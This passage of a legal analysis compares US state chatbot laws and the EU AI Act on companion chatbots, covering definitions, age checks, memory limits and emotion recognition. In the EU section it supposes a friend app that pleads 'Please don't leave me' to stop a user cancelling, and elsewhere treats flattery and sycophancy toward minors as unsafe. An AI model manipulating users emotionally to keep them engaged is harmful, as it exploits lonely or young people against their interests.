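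The most similar enacted law is Iowa's, which covers publicly accessible AI with "the primary purpose of simulating human conversation and interaction" (Iowa General Assembly, *S.F. 2417*). Because the purpose it tests for is conversation, a chatbot can meet the definition without acting as a friend. New York and Georgia also require an element of intent, through the word "designed", but only in combination with the three behaviours.

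### Proving behaviour and proving purpose

Transcripts are good evidence and fairly easy to get. An investigator can open an account, talk to the chatbot for a month and save everything. A family that sues may already have the conversations on a child's phone. Neither needs the company's cooperation to show that the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, asked about feelings and kept the subject personal.

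Deciding which transcripts count is harder. A chatbot that adapts to its users behaves differently with each of them, and Article 47 doesn't specify how often it must ask an emotional question to meet the definition. Suppose a general assistant holds ten million conversations a day and asks such a question in one of every 500. A regulator would point to the 20,000 conversations a day that contain one, and the operator would point to the 99.8% that don't.

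A chatbot's behaviour can also change when its operator replaces the model. The new model may ask more follow-up questions, for example, and bring a product under the law that was previously outside it. An operator whose product is close to the law's threshold would have to test it after every update and keep dated records. A regulator would need transcripts from the period of the alleged violation, because the current version may behave differently.

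Intent is more stable than behaviour, and operators know their own intent before launch. The maker of a tutor that chats encouragingly between exercises can be fairly confident that it did not design a companion. But an intent test may miss a general assistant that becomes a teenager's only confidant. Under such a test, Adam Raine's parents would have had to show that OpenAI designed ChatGPT for companionship or emotional interaction, although the company offers it for any task.

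Proof of purpose would come largely from the company's internal records, such as product plans, targets for how long users stay, staff messages about emotional attachment, and the written instructions that give a chatbot its persona. Hawley's original bill gave the Attorney General power to subpoena documents and testimony. The amended bill dropped both that power and the word "designed".

Even with the documents, "designed" is hard to apply to a system that learns, because no engineer writes the individual replies. If human raters prefer warm answers, a company that trains a model on their preferences may end up with a chatbot that sounds fond of its users, and could truthfully say that it never intended the chatbot to act like a friend.

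Courts don't have to accept that as a defence. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a case about a shop that sold drug paraphernalia, the US Supreme Court took "designed for use" to refer to an item's objective features, as the manufacturer had designed them. On that approach, a persona, a long memory and messages such as "I missed you" could be enough to prove the purpose. Courts could then apply an intent test without internal documents, but the test would be close to a behaviour test and would lose much of the protection it gives chatbots that become companions by accident.

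A Senate bill that Senator Husted's office (2026) published in July combines the approaches. It has a separate tier for chatbots "marketed, or reasonably used, for primarily educational purposes", but only if they are also "not capable" of offering companionship or therapeutic communication. That condition again raises the problem of what a determined user can get a general model to do.

### The friend app and the support bot

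| Definition | Friend app | Shop's support bot |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Covered if transcripts show unprompted emotional questions | Outside; customer-service exclusion as a fallback |
| Rhode Island | As in New York, with no need to show design | Outside, as in New York |
| Washington | Covered | May meet the core test, so the exclusion matters |
| GUARD Act as introduced | Covered; the advertising helps to prove design | Outside while it can discuss only the shop's business |
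| GUARD Act as amended | Covered because it shows persistent affection | Outside while it can discuss only the shop's business |

The friend app is an easy case under Washington's law and both versions of the GUARD Act, but a less straightforward one in New York and Rhode Island. It keeps details of the user's life and talks about personal matters, but those two states' laws require questions, and "I missed you" is a statement. An app that writes first every evening will almost certainly ask at some point whether the user is feeling better, and a few weeks of transcripts should show this. A regulator still has to find those questions, even though the app's advertising makes its purpose clear. Under the original GUARD Act, the slogan about a friend who is always there would have been strong evidence by itself.

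The support bot stores past complaints, which may satisfy New York's memory element, but it discusses orders and doesn't ask about feelings. It therefore fails the core test, and the exclusion isn't needed. It also isn't a "chatbot" under either version of the GUARD Act, provided it cannot respond on other topics. If the shop lets it answer general questions, it loses that protection, and the amended bill's phrase about emotional disclosures could then apply. For example, a customer might write that the lost parcel held her late mother's ring, and the bot would probably respond with sympathy.

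Washington's law poses the greatest risk to the shop. A bot with a first name, a cheerful manner and a record of past complaints gives human-like responses and can arguably sustain a relationship. The exclusion for customer service applies only if the bot does not "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions and generate outputs" likely to stir the user's emotions. The natural reading is that a bot loses the exclusion only by doing both, since the clause on voice devices has "or" in the same place. IAPP's *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate*, a commentary from the privacy profession's main association, warns that a chatbot used to build brand loyalty may easily fall into Washington's companion category. In New York, the shop could run the same bot without owing its customers anything under Article 47.

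## Covering nearly every chatbot and restricting features

An operator can stay outside New York's 2025 law by dropping one of the three behaviours in the law's definition. From 1 January 2027, that will no longer keep a chatbot free of regulation in the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed Senate Bill 9051-B on 28 October 2026, adding Article 48 to the General Business Law. It covers nearly every chatbot built on generative AI and bars a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" from conversations with anyone under 18. Under a feature restriction like this one, an operator's lawyers argue more about whether a particular reply was flattery than about whether the product is a companion.

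### From "advanced chatbot" to "covered AI companion"

As enacted, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as a generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The term includes the AI companions of Article 47, the 2025 law, but "is not limited to" them, so the word "companion" doesn't narrow the definition. General assistants and homework tutors both meet it. A bot that matches keywords to stored answers doesn't, because it isn't generative. The word "ongoing" may exclude a tool that answers once and stops, such as a search summary, but the article doesn't define the word. Article 47's exclusions don't exempt a product here, because an excluded product is still a generative system that adapts its replies.

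The January 2026 version of the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) regulated "advanced chatbots" and defined them in the same words as the later companion version. Senators kept the original term in their first round of amendments and replaced it with the companion label in the second, which made the bill sound narrower without reducing its coverage.

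The list of features changed more. In January most of the relationship features were grouped under a single heading, simulating "companionship or an interpersonal relationship", and one of them was having the chatbot refer to itself as "I", "my" or "me". The Business Council, the state's main employers' group, objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that a shopping assistant would break the rule by writing "I found three options for you". The next version from the New York State Senate dropped the pronoun ban. It also removed private lawsuits and the related presumption that a chatbot which had encouraged self-harm contributed to the injury. The last version took AI developers off the list of responsible parties, leaving operators and the individuals who control their compliance.

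Two other changes made the bill stricter. The January text barred flattery only where the chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety, while the enacted text bars any "flattery or sycophancy". The enacted text also no longer lists the features under a heading about relationships. Under the January text, an operator could have argued that a chatbot's opinion of a novel does not simulate a relationship, but the enacted text lists personal opinions as a separate item.

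### Users of unknown age

An operator may provide an unsafe feature only if the user is not a "covered minor" and the operator has used a permitted method to establish that. A covered minor is someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, so an anonymous visitor isn't one. The operator still can't offer that visitor unsafe features, because it has not used a permitted method to check.

The Business Council called this a contradiction between an actual-knowledge standard and a universal age check. The two conditions are compatible, but as the group feared, adults get the children's version until they show their age. A visitor's own statement of age counts only if the visitor admits to being a minor. The operator must offer more than one way to check age, and at least one must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous. An operator that doesn't want to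 check ages can remove the features for everyone in New York.

### The twelve features

The twelve features fall into six groups:

- Posing as a person: suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions; implying a personal or professional relationship, or the role of an authority figure; deceiving minors about its mechanical nature.
- Emotional and opinionated talk: personal opinions or emotional appeals; flattery or sycophancy; unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions.
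- Memory: using personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before.
- Harmful content: promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse; encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help; sexually explicit material.
- Engagement: outputs that put holding the user's attention above the chatbot's safety guardrails.
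- Additions: any other design feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, if the attorney general names it in a regulation.

The friend app's "I missed you" plainly suggests emotion. A homework product that introduces itself as "your tutor" is a harder case, but it may already imply a professional relationship. A chatbot that says in every reply that it is an AI can still breach most of the list, because only one named feature depends on deception. Even that feature requires only that an output tends to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking" ones.

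The ban on opinions covers "prompted or unprompted" outputs, so it applies even when a pupil asks for one. If she asks which of two essay openings is better, "I like the second one" is framed as a personal opinion, while "The second one states the argument sooner" probably isn't. An operator can train a model to prefer the second form. Praise is harder to rephrase. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a chatbot tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that". The sentence could be encouragement or forbidden flattery, and it might also suggest a human emotion, but a child who has just disclosed abuse probably ought to hear something like it.

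The item on emotional questions repeats Article 47 almost word for word but adds "or content", so it also covers remarks. According to Brinsa, the Future of Privacy Forum noticed that behaviour that marked a product as a companion in 2025 counts as unsafe for minors a year later. An operator that removes emotional questions for every user, to comply with Article 48 without checking ages, takes its chatbot out of Article 47 and no longer has to provide the 2025 law's protocol for suicidal thoughts to anyone. Article 48 forbids a chatbot to promote suicide, but it doesn't require the chatbot to refer a suicidal child to help. Article 48 states that it does not amend Article 47, so only the legislature can close this gap. The simplest fix would be to attach the protocol to the wider definition.

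### One bad reply

The article defines unsafe features as "design features that, at any point during" an interaction, produce the listed outputs. According to Brinsa, the Future of Privacy Forum worries that a single unexpected output could make an operator liable. "Design features" suggests something the operator built or at least left in place, which hardly describes a reply that appears once in a million conversations, but "at any point" suggests that one moment in one conversation is enough. A court could reconcile these readings by treating the model's tendency to flatter as the feature and the single reply as evidence of it.

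The statute doesn't settle whether each conversation or the feature itself counts as a violation, and the difference could be expensive. Suppose a general assistant has 200,000 users under 18 in New York, each holding ten conversations a week, and it flatters the user in one of every 10,000 conversations. That makes 200 flattering conversations a week. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, so if each conversation is a violation, the maximum is $5 million for one week. If the feature is the violation, the maximum might be $25,000.

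Brinsa points out that the "reasonable measures", risk assessments and audits in California's Adam's Law give a company a process it can show a regulator. New York has no equivalent. The Business Council also complained that an operator acting in good faith gets no notice or time to correct a fault. The attorney general can choose not to pursue a stray reply, but an operator can't rely on that.

### The twelve-hour memory limit

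The memory rule restricts the use of information about a user's mental or physical health or well-being, or about "matters personal to the user", if the chatbot acquired it from the user more than twelve hours earlier "or in any previous user session". Because of the "or", the restriction applies as soon as a session ends, so the time limit matters only in sessions longer than twelve hours.

Article 48 doesn't define "session", so the rule's effect may depend on the operator's design. If closing the app ends a session, a boy who mentions a panic attack at 4 p.m. and reopens the app ten minutes later has started a new one, and the chatbot can't take the attack into account. If a session lasts as long as a chat thread stays open, the chatbot can use the information until 4 a.m. Operators therefore have a reason to define sessions broadly, though the twelve-hour limit stops them from extending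 one indefinitely.

Even within one long thread, compliance takes some engineering. A chatbot normally keeps track of a conversation by feeding the earlier messages back into the model with each new one. After twelve hours, the operator would have to filter out the personal messages and keep the rest, but it isn't always clear which messages are personal. For example, it helps a tutor to know that a pupil struggles with fractions, but that information is arguably personal.

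At the signing, Hochul said chatbots would no longer be allowed "to keep sensitive information" about a minor's health, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The law's text is narrower than her description because it restricts use but not storage, and broader because it has no exception for uses that protect the child. Brinsa cites a Future of Privacy Forum example in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar containing peanuts. The law may bar the chatbot from using the earlier message to warn the child.

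The same problem affects mental health. If a girl writes on Monday that she wants to die and on Tuesday that she can't sleep, the second message means much more in light of the first. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require operators to have escalation procedures for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis, according to Tobey and colleagues. Those procedures work better if the system can remember earlier messages. An operator in New York might argue that a separate safety monitor is not one of the chatbot's "companion design features", and a court might well agree. An exception for information used to protect the user's health or safety could avoid this argument.

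### Exclusions that depend on what the bot can't do

Article 48 excludes chatbots that an operator offers solely for customer service, or solely for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", but in both cases only if the chatbot "is unable to respond" on other topics. It also excludes systems that a business uses internally.

Article 48's exclusion is stricter than those described so far and easier to check, because an investigator can try to talk to the bot about an unrelated topic such as football. Under California's "used only for" wording, a shop might lose its exclusion because one customer used its bot for companionship. Generative models are hard to confine completely, though, and Article 48 doesn't indicate whether a bot is still "unable" to discuss football if a user can trick it into doing so.

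There is no exclusion for educational chatbots. A mathematics tutor might qualify as technical assistance if it refuses every other subject, but a tutor for all school subjects is very unlikely to. The Business Council raised the case of a school district that deploys a reading assistant. It is doubtful that a public district would be an operator, because the definition of operator lists persons, firms and business entities. A company that provides the assistant to pupils would be an operator.

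### Tutors, vagueness and free speech

One of the opponents' two main complaints was that the bill's definition covers products that have little to do with the harm it targets. In a June 2026 letter, CCIA gave AI tutors, language apps and research tools as examples. According to Brinsa, Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, said the law could force companies to restrict homework help and coding assistants.

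The other complaint was that nobody can tell in advance which replies are lawful. CCIA noted that a ban on encouraging users "to self-isolate" could prohibit ordinary public health advice, such as telling a child with an infection to stay home. It also proposed protecting only children under 13, as the federal children's privacy law does, and warned that teenagers would move to foreign services beyond the state's reach.

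Supporters answered the first complaint. Senator Kristen Gonzalez wrote the bill with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. Common Sense Media's fact sheet, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, argues that even more young people use general-purpose chatbots than companions, and that general-purpose chatbots can do the same kinds of harm. A child who starts with homework and moves on to personal matters is more likely to take the replies for advice from a trusted friend. That is a good reason for a wide definition, and Adam Raine's case fits it. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, cited Raine's death before the chamber passed it unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

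The replies to the vagueness objection are weaker. Legislators removed the pronoun ban, the clearest example of overreach, but a general assistant can be dangerous even if its praise is not. Gluck's objection that the line between ordinary and forbidden chatbot responses is unclear still stands. The attorney general could, however, define flattery and sessions by regulation, since the article allows rules necessary to carry it out.

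Tech:NYC also raised the First Amendment. Vagueness matters there because a company that can't tell what a law bans will block lawful speech to avoid breaking it. The ban on personal opinions has a further weakness because it depends on what the chatbot communicates. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that a state has no free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornographic websites, which would help New York defend the provision on sexual material but not the one on opinions. The state can reply that it regulates the design of a product, and courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

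As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have challenged Article 48 in court. NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, sued New York on 13 November, but over a different law, which requires social media services to display warnings written by the state (Foster (2026) sets out NetChoice's case in *NetChoice Sues New York*). That law compels speech, whereas Article 48 forbids it.

The law takes effect 65 days after Hochul signed it. The January version would have given operators 180 days, until late April 2027. Brinsa considers the deadline unsettled, so operators should watch for amendments when the legislature returns.

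### Five states with broad definitions and softer duties

If Tobey and colleagues classify them correctly, the laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska also start from a wide definition, based on whether a bot simulates human conversation. That test is a little narrower than New York's. The maker of a coding assistant could argue that its product writes code and doesn't simulate human conversation, but could hardly deny that it gives adaptive responses. Iowa's law is narrower still because simulating conversation must be the bot's primary purpose.

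The effect of so wide a definition depends largely on the duties it triggers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's tracker, Colorado and Iowa require chatbots to remind all users every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. Idaho and Nebraska require the three-hour reminder only for minors. Connecticut requires a three-hour reminder for everyone and an hourly one for minors. An operator can satisfy these rules with a timer, so a tutoring company that the definition covers by accident loses little. If New York's law covered the same company by accident, the company could lose the ability to offer a product that ignores users' ages.

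Connecticut also has a much stricter rule, which bans offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot could engage in certain harmful interactions. Its list of these interactions is longer than other states' lists and includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions. The rule resembles the one in California's vetoed AB 1064, but that bill applied only to chatbots that showed three companion behaviours. Connecticut's rule could affect more products if those who read its definition broadly are right.

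Connecticut's "reasonably foreseeable" standard has a limit that California's "capable" standard lacks. It probably excludes a harm that only an expert attacker could produce. But lawsuits, published tests and an operator's own experiments all add to the harms the operator should foresee. An operator can't avoid the rule by refusing to test, because the standard covers what a reasonable company would foresee. A Connecticut regulator could also act against a chatbot that has never had a harmful conversation, while New York's attorney general would normally start from a reply a chatbot had already given.

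### Colorado's proposed rules

Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act requires "technically feasible measures" against certain sexual content for minors, and "reasonable measures" against responses that simulate "emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports". Read literally, the second requirement covers a chatbot that acts as if it depends on the child ("please don't go, I'll be lonely") but does not clearly cover one that makes the child depend on it.

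The attorney general proposed rules on 11 August 2026, although the act doesn't require any. Tobey and colleagues report that the proposal lists factors for judging whether an operator's measures were adequate, including how available and effective its safeguards were and how well it tested and monitored its system, corrected faults and documented the work. An operator whose chatbot gives one bad reply in a million could point to its test records, but it isn't clear that they would help it in New York. The factors concern what a covered operator must do, so they don't help a company decide whether the act covers its product.

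The public had until 26 October to comment on the rules, which also deal with Colorado's law on automated decisions. The rules are not binding until the attorney general adopts a final version. Tobey and colleagues expect that version to influence other states because no other state has comparable guidance.

### New Jersey's proposal to treat chatbots as products

Whether a chatbot counts as a companion would hardly matter under A5607, a New Jersey bill that covers customer service and productivity tools as well as general assistants. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) explains that the bill would classify chatbots as consumer products and require providers to ensure that using them "does not cause injury to a user". A provider could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care, and the bill also applies to businesses that only distribute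 a chatbot.

The bill follows a model by the advocacy groups Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay. It would also ban the sale of chat logs and generally limit their storage to two years. Each breach of its specific requirements could cost $5,000, and injured users could sue for actual damages. Legislators introduced the bill on 5 October 2026. It cleared its first committee by five votes to one on 19 October and was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee in mid-November.

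Under this approach, the operator of a harmless chatbot owes little, whatever personality the chatbot has, and the operator of a harmful one can't escape liability by showing that it wasn't designed as a friend. The difficulty is then causation, since a family would still have to prove that the chatbot, and not an illness or a crisis at school, caused the injury. The approach also gives operators less guidance before launch, because it describes a result to avoid, not a feature to remove.

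| Law or bill | What breaks the rule on harm | Does reasonable care help the operator? |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 48 | Providing any of twelve features to a user not shown to be an adult | The text provides no such defence |
| Colorado | Failing to take reasonable or technically feasible measures to protect minors | Yes, since care is what the duty requires |
| Connecticut | Offering minors a bot foreseeably capable of listed harms | Partly, since good safeguards make a harm less foreseeable |
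| New Jersey, A5607 (bill) | Injury to a user | No |

### What the friend app and the support bot would have to change

In New York, the friend app's operator has to choose between checking ages and rebuilding the product. If it checks, verified adults can keep the affectionate character and its long memory. Minors and users who decline the check would lose most of what the app advertises, because their companion would not show feelings, remember earlier conversations or message first to ask how they are. In Colorado, the operator could keep more of the character for teenagers if it took reasonable steps to prevent scenes of loneliness and dependence and kept records of those steps.

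New York's exclusion covers the shop's support bot as long as it can discuss only orders, returns and the shop's products, even if it has a first name and apologizes. If the shop lets it answer general questions, the exclusion no longer applies. A reply such as "I'm so sorry, I know how upsetting this is" could then count as suggesting a human emotion and commenting on the customer's feelings uninvited, and the shop would have to check the age of customers asking about a parcel or make the bot less sympathetic.

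## The EU AI Act: emotions read from the body, not from words

The European Union has no law that defines a companion chatbot. Its 2024 AI Act bans some uses of AI, puts heavy duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and sets transparency rules for certain others. Acting as a companion does not by itself put a chatbot in any of these groups. In May 2026, Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, found no specific EU framework for AI companions, but thought the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, might each cover some of them.

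The AI Act has a category for software that deals with feelings, called emotion recognition systems. It covers only what a system infers from a person's body, so it leaves out companion chatbots that infer feelings only from words.

### What counts as emotion recognition

Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Article 3(34) defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The GDPR's definition also requires that the data allow or confirm the person's unique identification. The AI Act omits that condition, so the results of analysing someone's voice can count as biometric data even if they could not identify the speaker.

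The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the most detailed reading of these words. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but national regulators will probably start from them. Although the guidelines concern the Act's bans, the Commission limits the ban on inferring emotions to biometric data, as the definition does, so its examples help with both.

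The Commission interprets "emotions" broadly. The Act's preamble lists sadness, shame, satisfaction and several others. Loneliness isn't among them, but the list isn't exhaustive. Pain and tiredness don't count because they are physical states. Concluding from a smile that someone is happy is emotion recognition, but only noting the smile isn't. A company can't avoid the rule by calling the result an "attitude".

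The ban's biometric requirement excludes the content of typed conversation. According to the Commission, behavioural biometrics capture how people move and use their muscles, for instance their gait, voice, eye movements and keystrokes. Inferring emotion from the rhythm of someone's typing therefore falls inside the ban, but inferring it from what they write does not. The Commission's example is a system that analyses the tone of an article, which is quite different from a private message to a chatbot. But its reason, that text isn't biometric data, applies equally to a chat.

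A lawyer could argue that a person's writing style is itself a behavioural characteristic, since software can sometimes identify an author by it. The wording of Article 3(34) gives this argument some support, but it would erase the Commission's distinction between what a person types and how they type it, and a regulator is unlikely to accept it.

### "I feel alone", typed and spoken

If a woman types "I feel alone" to the friend app, the language model can easily infer how she feels. The app replies tenderly, stores her message and asks about it the next day. Because it infers her feelings only from her words, it is not an emotion recognition system under the Act. That would still be true if the company ran a second program that scored every message for sadness and used the scores to decide when to send notifications.

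If she says the same words aloud to a version that concludes from the pitch and pace of her voice that she is sad, the app is inferring an emotion from biometric data. That makes it an emotion recognition system if the company built it to do this, though its reply might be word for word the same.

A third version would transcribe her speech and pass only the transcript to the language model. This app would be outside the definition even though she spoke to it, because the model works only from text. A typed version would be inside the definition if it also inferred her emotions from how long she hesitated between keys. She couldn't tell from the conversation which version she was using, so a regulator would have to look at how the company processes the sound or the keystrokes.

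It is reasonable to treat emotions read from the body differently from those read from words, because a voice can reveal what the speaker has chosen not to say. If a woman says "I'm fine" in a flat tone, only a system that analyses tone will conclude otherwise. If she writes that she feels alone, she has at least chosen to disclose it. The Act's preamble also expresses doubt that systems that read emotions from the body are reliable, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations.

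Companion chatbots weaken that last point because they influence what people choose to disclose. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) observe in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* that chatbots invite people to disclose their inner states and then perform care in response. An app that asks users every evening how they are feeling has little need to analyse their voices. *AI companions are breaking hearts* (2025), a commentary from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, similarly criticises the Act's emotion rules for ignoring the conversational patterns these products rely on.

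### What the label leads to

An operator whose product meets the definition faces three rules. The strictest, Article 5(1)(f), bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A school could not give pupils a study companion that judged from their voices whether they were frustrated, but it could give them one that judged this from what they typed.

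The ban doesn't apply outside those settings. *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, a summary by the law firm CMS, gives a call centre that tracks its customers' emotions by voice as an example of a use the ban doesn't cover. The shop in the running example could therefore add a voice line to its support bot and have it detect angry customers, but couldn't use the same software to monitor its staff's moods.

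Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes AI systems "intended to be used for emotion recognition". The provider (the company that develops such a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name) must manage risks, keep technical records, arrange for human oversight and show that the system conforms to the Act before selling it. The risk assessment must cover health and fundamental rights and consider effects on minors, so the maker of a companion that recognises emotions from the user's voice would have to look at emotional dependence. This part of the Act places no such duty on the maker of an otherwise identical companion that only reads text.

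Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption, and a companion chatbot that tracks a user's moods over time almost certainly profiles that user.

The third rule, Article 50(3), requires the deployer of an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. This fits a shop that buys voice software to read its customers' emotions. It fits a companion app less well, because the user is a private individual and the company might argue that it is only the provider. A company that runs the service on its own servers is better seen as both provider and deployer, but the Act would be clearer if Article 50(3) named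 providers too.

### Recognising an emotion and evoking one

Even if the definition covered text, it would still miss most of what makes a chatbot a companion, because emotion recognition concerns what a system infers about a person. When the friend app says "I missed you", it is making a claim about its own supposed feelings. An app could declare its love every hour without inferring anything about the user, and the definition would not cover it. Call-centre software that silently labels customers as angry is clearly emotion recognition, although people don't become attached to it.

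Evoking an emotion is a separate matter because it concerns the user's response. A text-only chatbot with no persona can make someone feel cared for by answering patiently late at night. The American laws covered so far treat persona, memory and emotional questions as signs that a bond may form, but Article 3(39) uses none of these signs.

Teo and colleagues think debates about "emotional AI" have focused too much on recognizing emotions. They contrast recognition with "emulated empathy", Andrew McStay and Vian Bakir's term for AI that simulates an empathic response without feeling anything. Nobody has to design this behavior, since a language model picks up the mood of a conversation from its wording and continues in the same tone. Teo and colleagues add that responsibility is harder to assign when users' feedback has made the system warmer.

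To cover emulated empathy, a rule would need to address the system's outputs, as New York's Article 48 does when it restricts outputs that suggest human emotions. Deleting "biometric" from the EU definition would extend it to any program that detects sentiment in text, including a tool that sorts customer reviews into pleased and annoyed, and the definition would still not mention affection.

### Intended purpose against capability

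Much of the Act depends on a system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. This resembles the intent test, but the main evidence is what the company has written for customers and regulators, so there is less need to search its internal messages.

Suppose a tester asks a general assistant in voice mode, "How do I sound today?" and it answers that she sounds upset. Under a capability test like California's, this exchange is strong evidence. Under Annex III, the provider can reply that it offers the system for conversation and never intended it for emotion recognition. That reply fails if the provider advertises on its website that the assistant "hears how you feel".

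The same software may therefore be high-risk under one description and not under another. In the EU, the provider of a voice companion could avoid the high-risk classification by rewriting its sales pages, as long as the technical documentation supported the new description, whereas the friend app's operator in California gains nothing by renaming it a journal. An EU authority could reject a description that the design plainly contradicts, but it would have to prove the contradiction.

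Two details narrow this loophole. Under Article 25, a company becomes a provider if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. A start-up that sells a general voice model as a mood-sensing friend therefore can't rely on the original developer's documentation, which describes a more modest purpose. In a footnote to its guidelines, the Commission also suggests that the ban in workplaces and schools may apply to technology "capable of inferring emotions" when a company puts it on the market. Article 5(1)(f) doesn't contain those words, and taken literally, this capability test would make it risky to sell any voice-enabled general assistant to a school.

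A test of purpose is harder to apply to companionship. Teo and colleagues cite MIT research in which people had mostly drifted into relationships with chatbots instead of seeking them out. Sales pages and manuals do not describe a use that neither the provider nor the user planned.

### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Article 50(1) applies to far more chatbots than the emotion rules do. Providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people must design those systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. This covers friend apps, support bots and all general assistants, typed or spoken, whether or not they count as companions.

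The duty to notify users is light, however. The Act requires no notice where it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, considering the context, that they are dealing with an AI. An app that advertises "your AI friend" could argue that its users need no notice. Where notice is required, the provider must give it by the first interaction but doesn't have to repeat it. Someone who talks to the same companion every night for two years might see one sentence on the first evening. New York's 2025 law requires a notice every three hours of continued conversation.

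More notices that a chatbot is an AI might not do much to prevent attachment. Article 50(1) prevents deception about what the user is talking to, but it was never likely to stop users from becoming attached. The Bennett School quotes a Reddit user who says of an AI companion, "I don't doubt the reality of my relationship with her".

### Manipulation, vulnerability and significant harm

Two of the Act's bans could apply to a companion chatbot whatever kind of data it uses. Both apply at home as well as at work, and to general assistants as well as companions. The Bennett School's commentary describes the prohibited practices as focusing on workplaces and schools, which is true of the ban on emotion inference but not of these two.

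Article 5(1)(a) has several conditions, and all of them must hold:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their objective or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision.
- The person takes a decision that he or she would not otherwise have taken.
- The result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

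Suppose a man tries to cancel the friend app and it answers, "Please don't leave me, I'll be all alone". He stays for two more years at €12 a month. The plea is arguably a manipulative technique, and it may well have changed his decision. But the Commission's guidelines exclude manipulative systems from the ban if they are unlikely to cause significant harm, and a regulator would struggle to call his €288 loss significant. If he had also stopped seeing his friends and become severely depressed, the harm would qualify, but the regulator would have to connect it to the app.

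The preamble helps a little, since it covers harms that build up over time and does not require the provider to have intended them. Still, the word "purposefully" lets an operator argue that its chatbot learned to plead in training and that nobody chose pleading as a technique. That argument is weaker for the distortion of behaviour, because the Act refers to the "objective" or the "effect" of the technique.

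Article 5(1)(b) is more promising for children. It bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic circumstances, if the system aims to materially distort their behaviour or has that effect, and this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It doesn't require a manipulative technique. If a case like Sewell Setzer's arose in the EU, the child's age would count as a vulnerability and a suicide would plainly count as significant harm. The dispute would be over whether the chatbot exploited the child's age and materially distorted his behaviour. The same analysis would apply to a case like Adam Raine's, even though ChatGPT is a general assistant.

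Lonely adults fit the law's categories of vulnerability less well. The preamble's examples of a social or economic situation are people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities, and recent bereavement doesn't resemble either. Teo and colleagues also describe "emergent vulnerability", in which a user who is secure at first may become vulnerable because of the relationship with the chatbot, while the law applies to traits the person already had.

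BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which the European consumer organisation produced with a Sciences Po law clinic, tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI and reviewed the EU rules that might apply to them. It found that Article 5 has limited reach, partly because it is unclear which companion practices count as manipulative or deceptive. That seems right for everyday cases, since an operator can learn from Article 5 that it must not drive users to serious harm, but not whether its app may say "I missed you".

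### Dates and fines

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the two transparency duties since 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were also due to apply in August 2026, but EU legislators amended the Act that year and postponed them to 2 December 2027.

| Rule | What triggers it | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Manipulation or exploited vulnerability, with significant harm caused or likely | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
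| Article 5(1)(f) | Inferring emotions from biometric data at work or in education | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% |
| Article 50(1) | Any AI system intended to interact directly with people | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Article 50(3) | Using an emotion recognition system on people | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Annex III, point 1(c) | A system intended for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |

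The limit is the higher of the two figures, or the lower one for small companies. A voice companion already on the market when the high-risk duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Companies replace the models behind these products so often that the exemption may not last long, though the Act leaves room to argue about which updates are significant.

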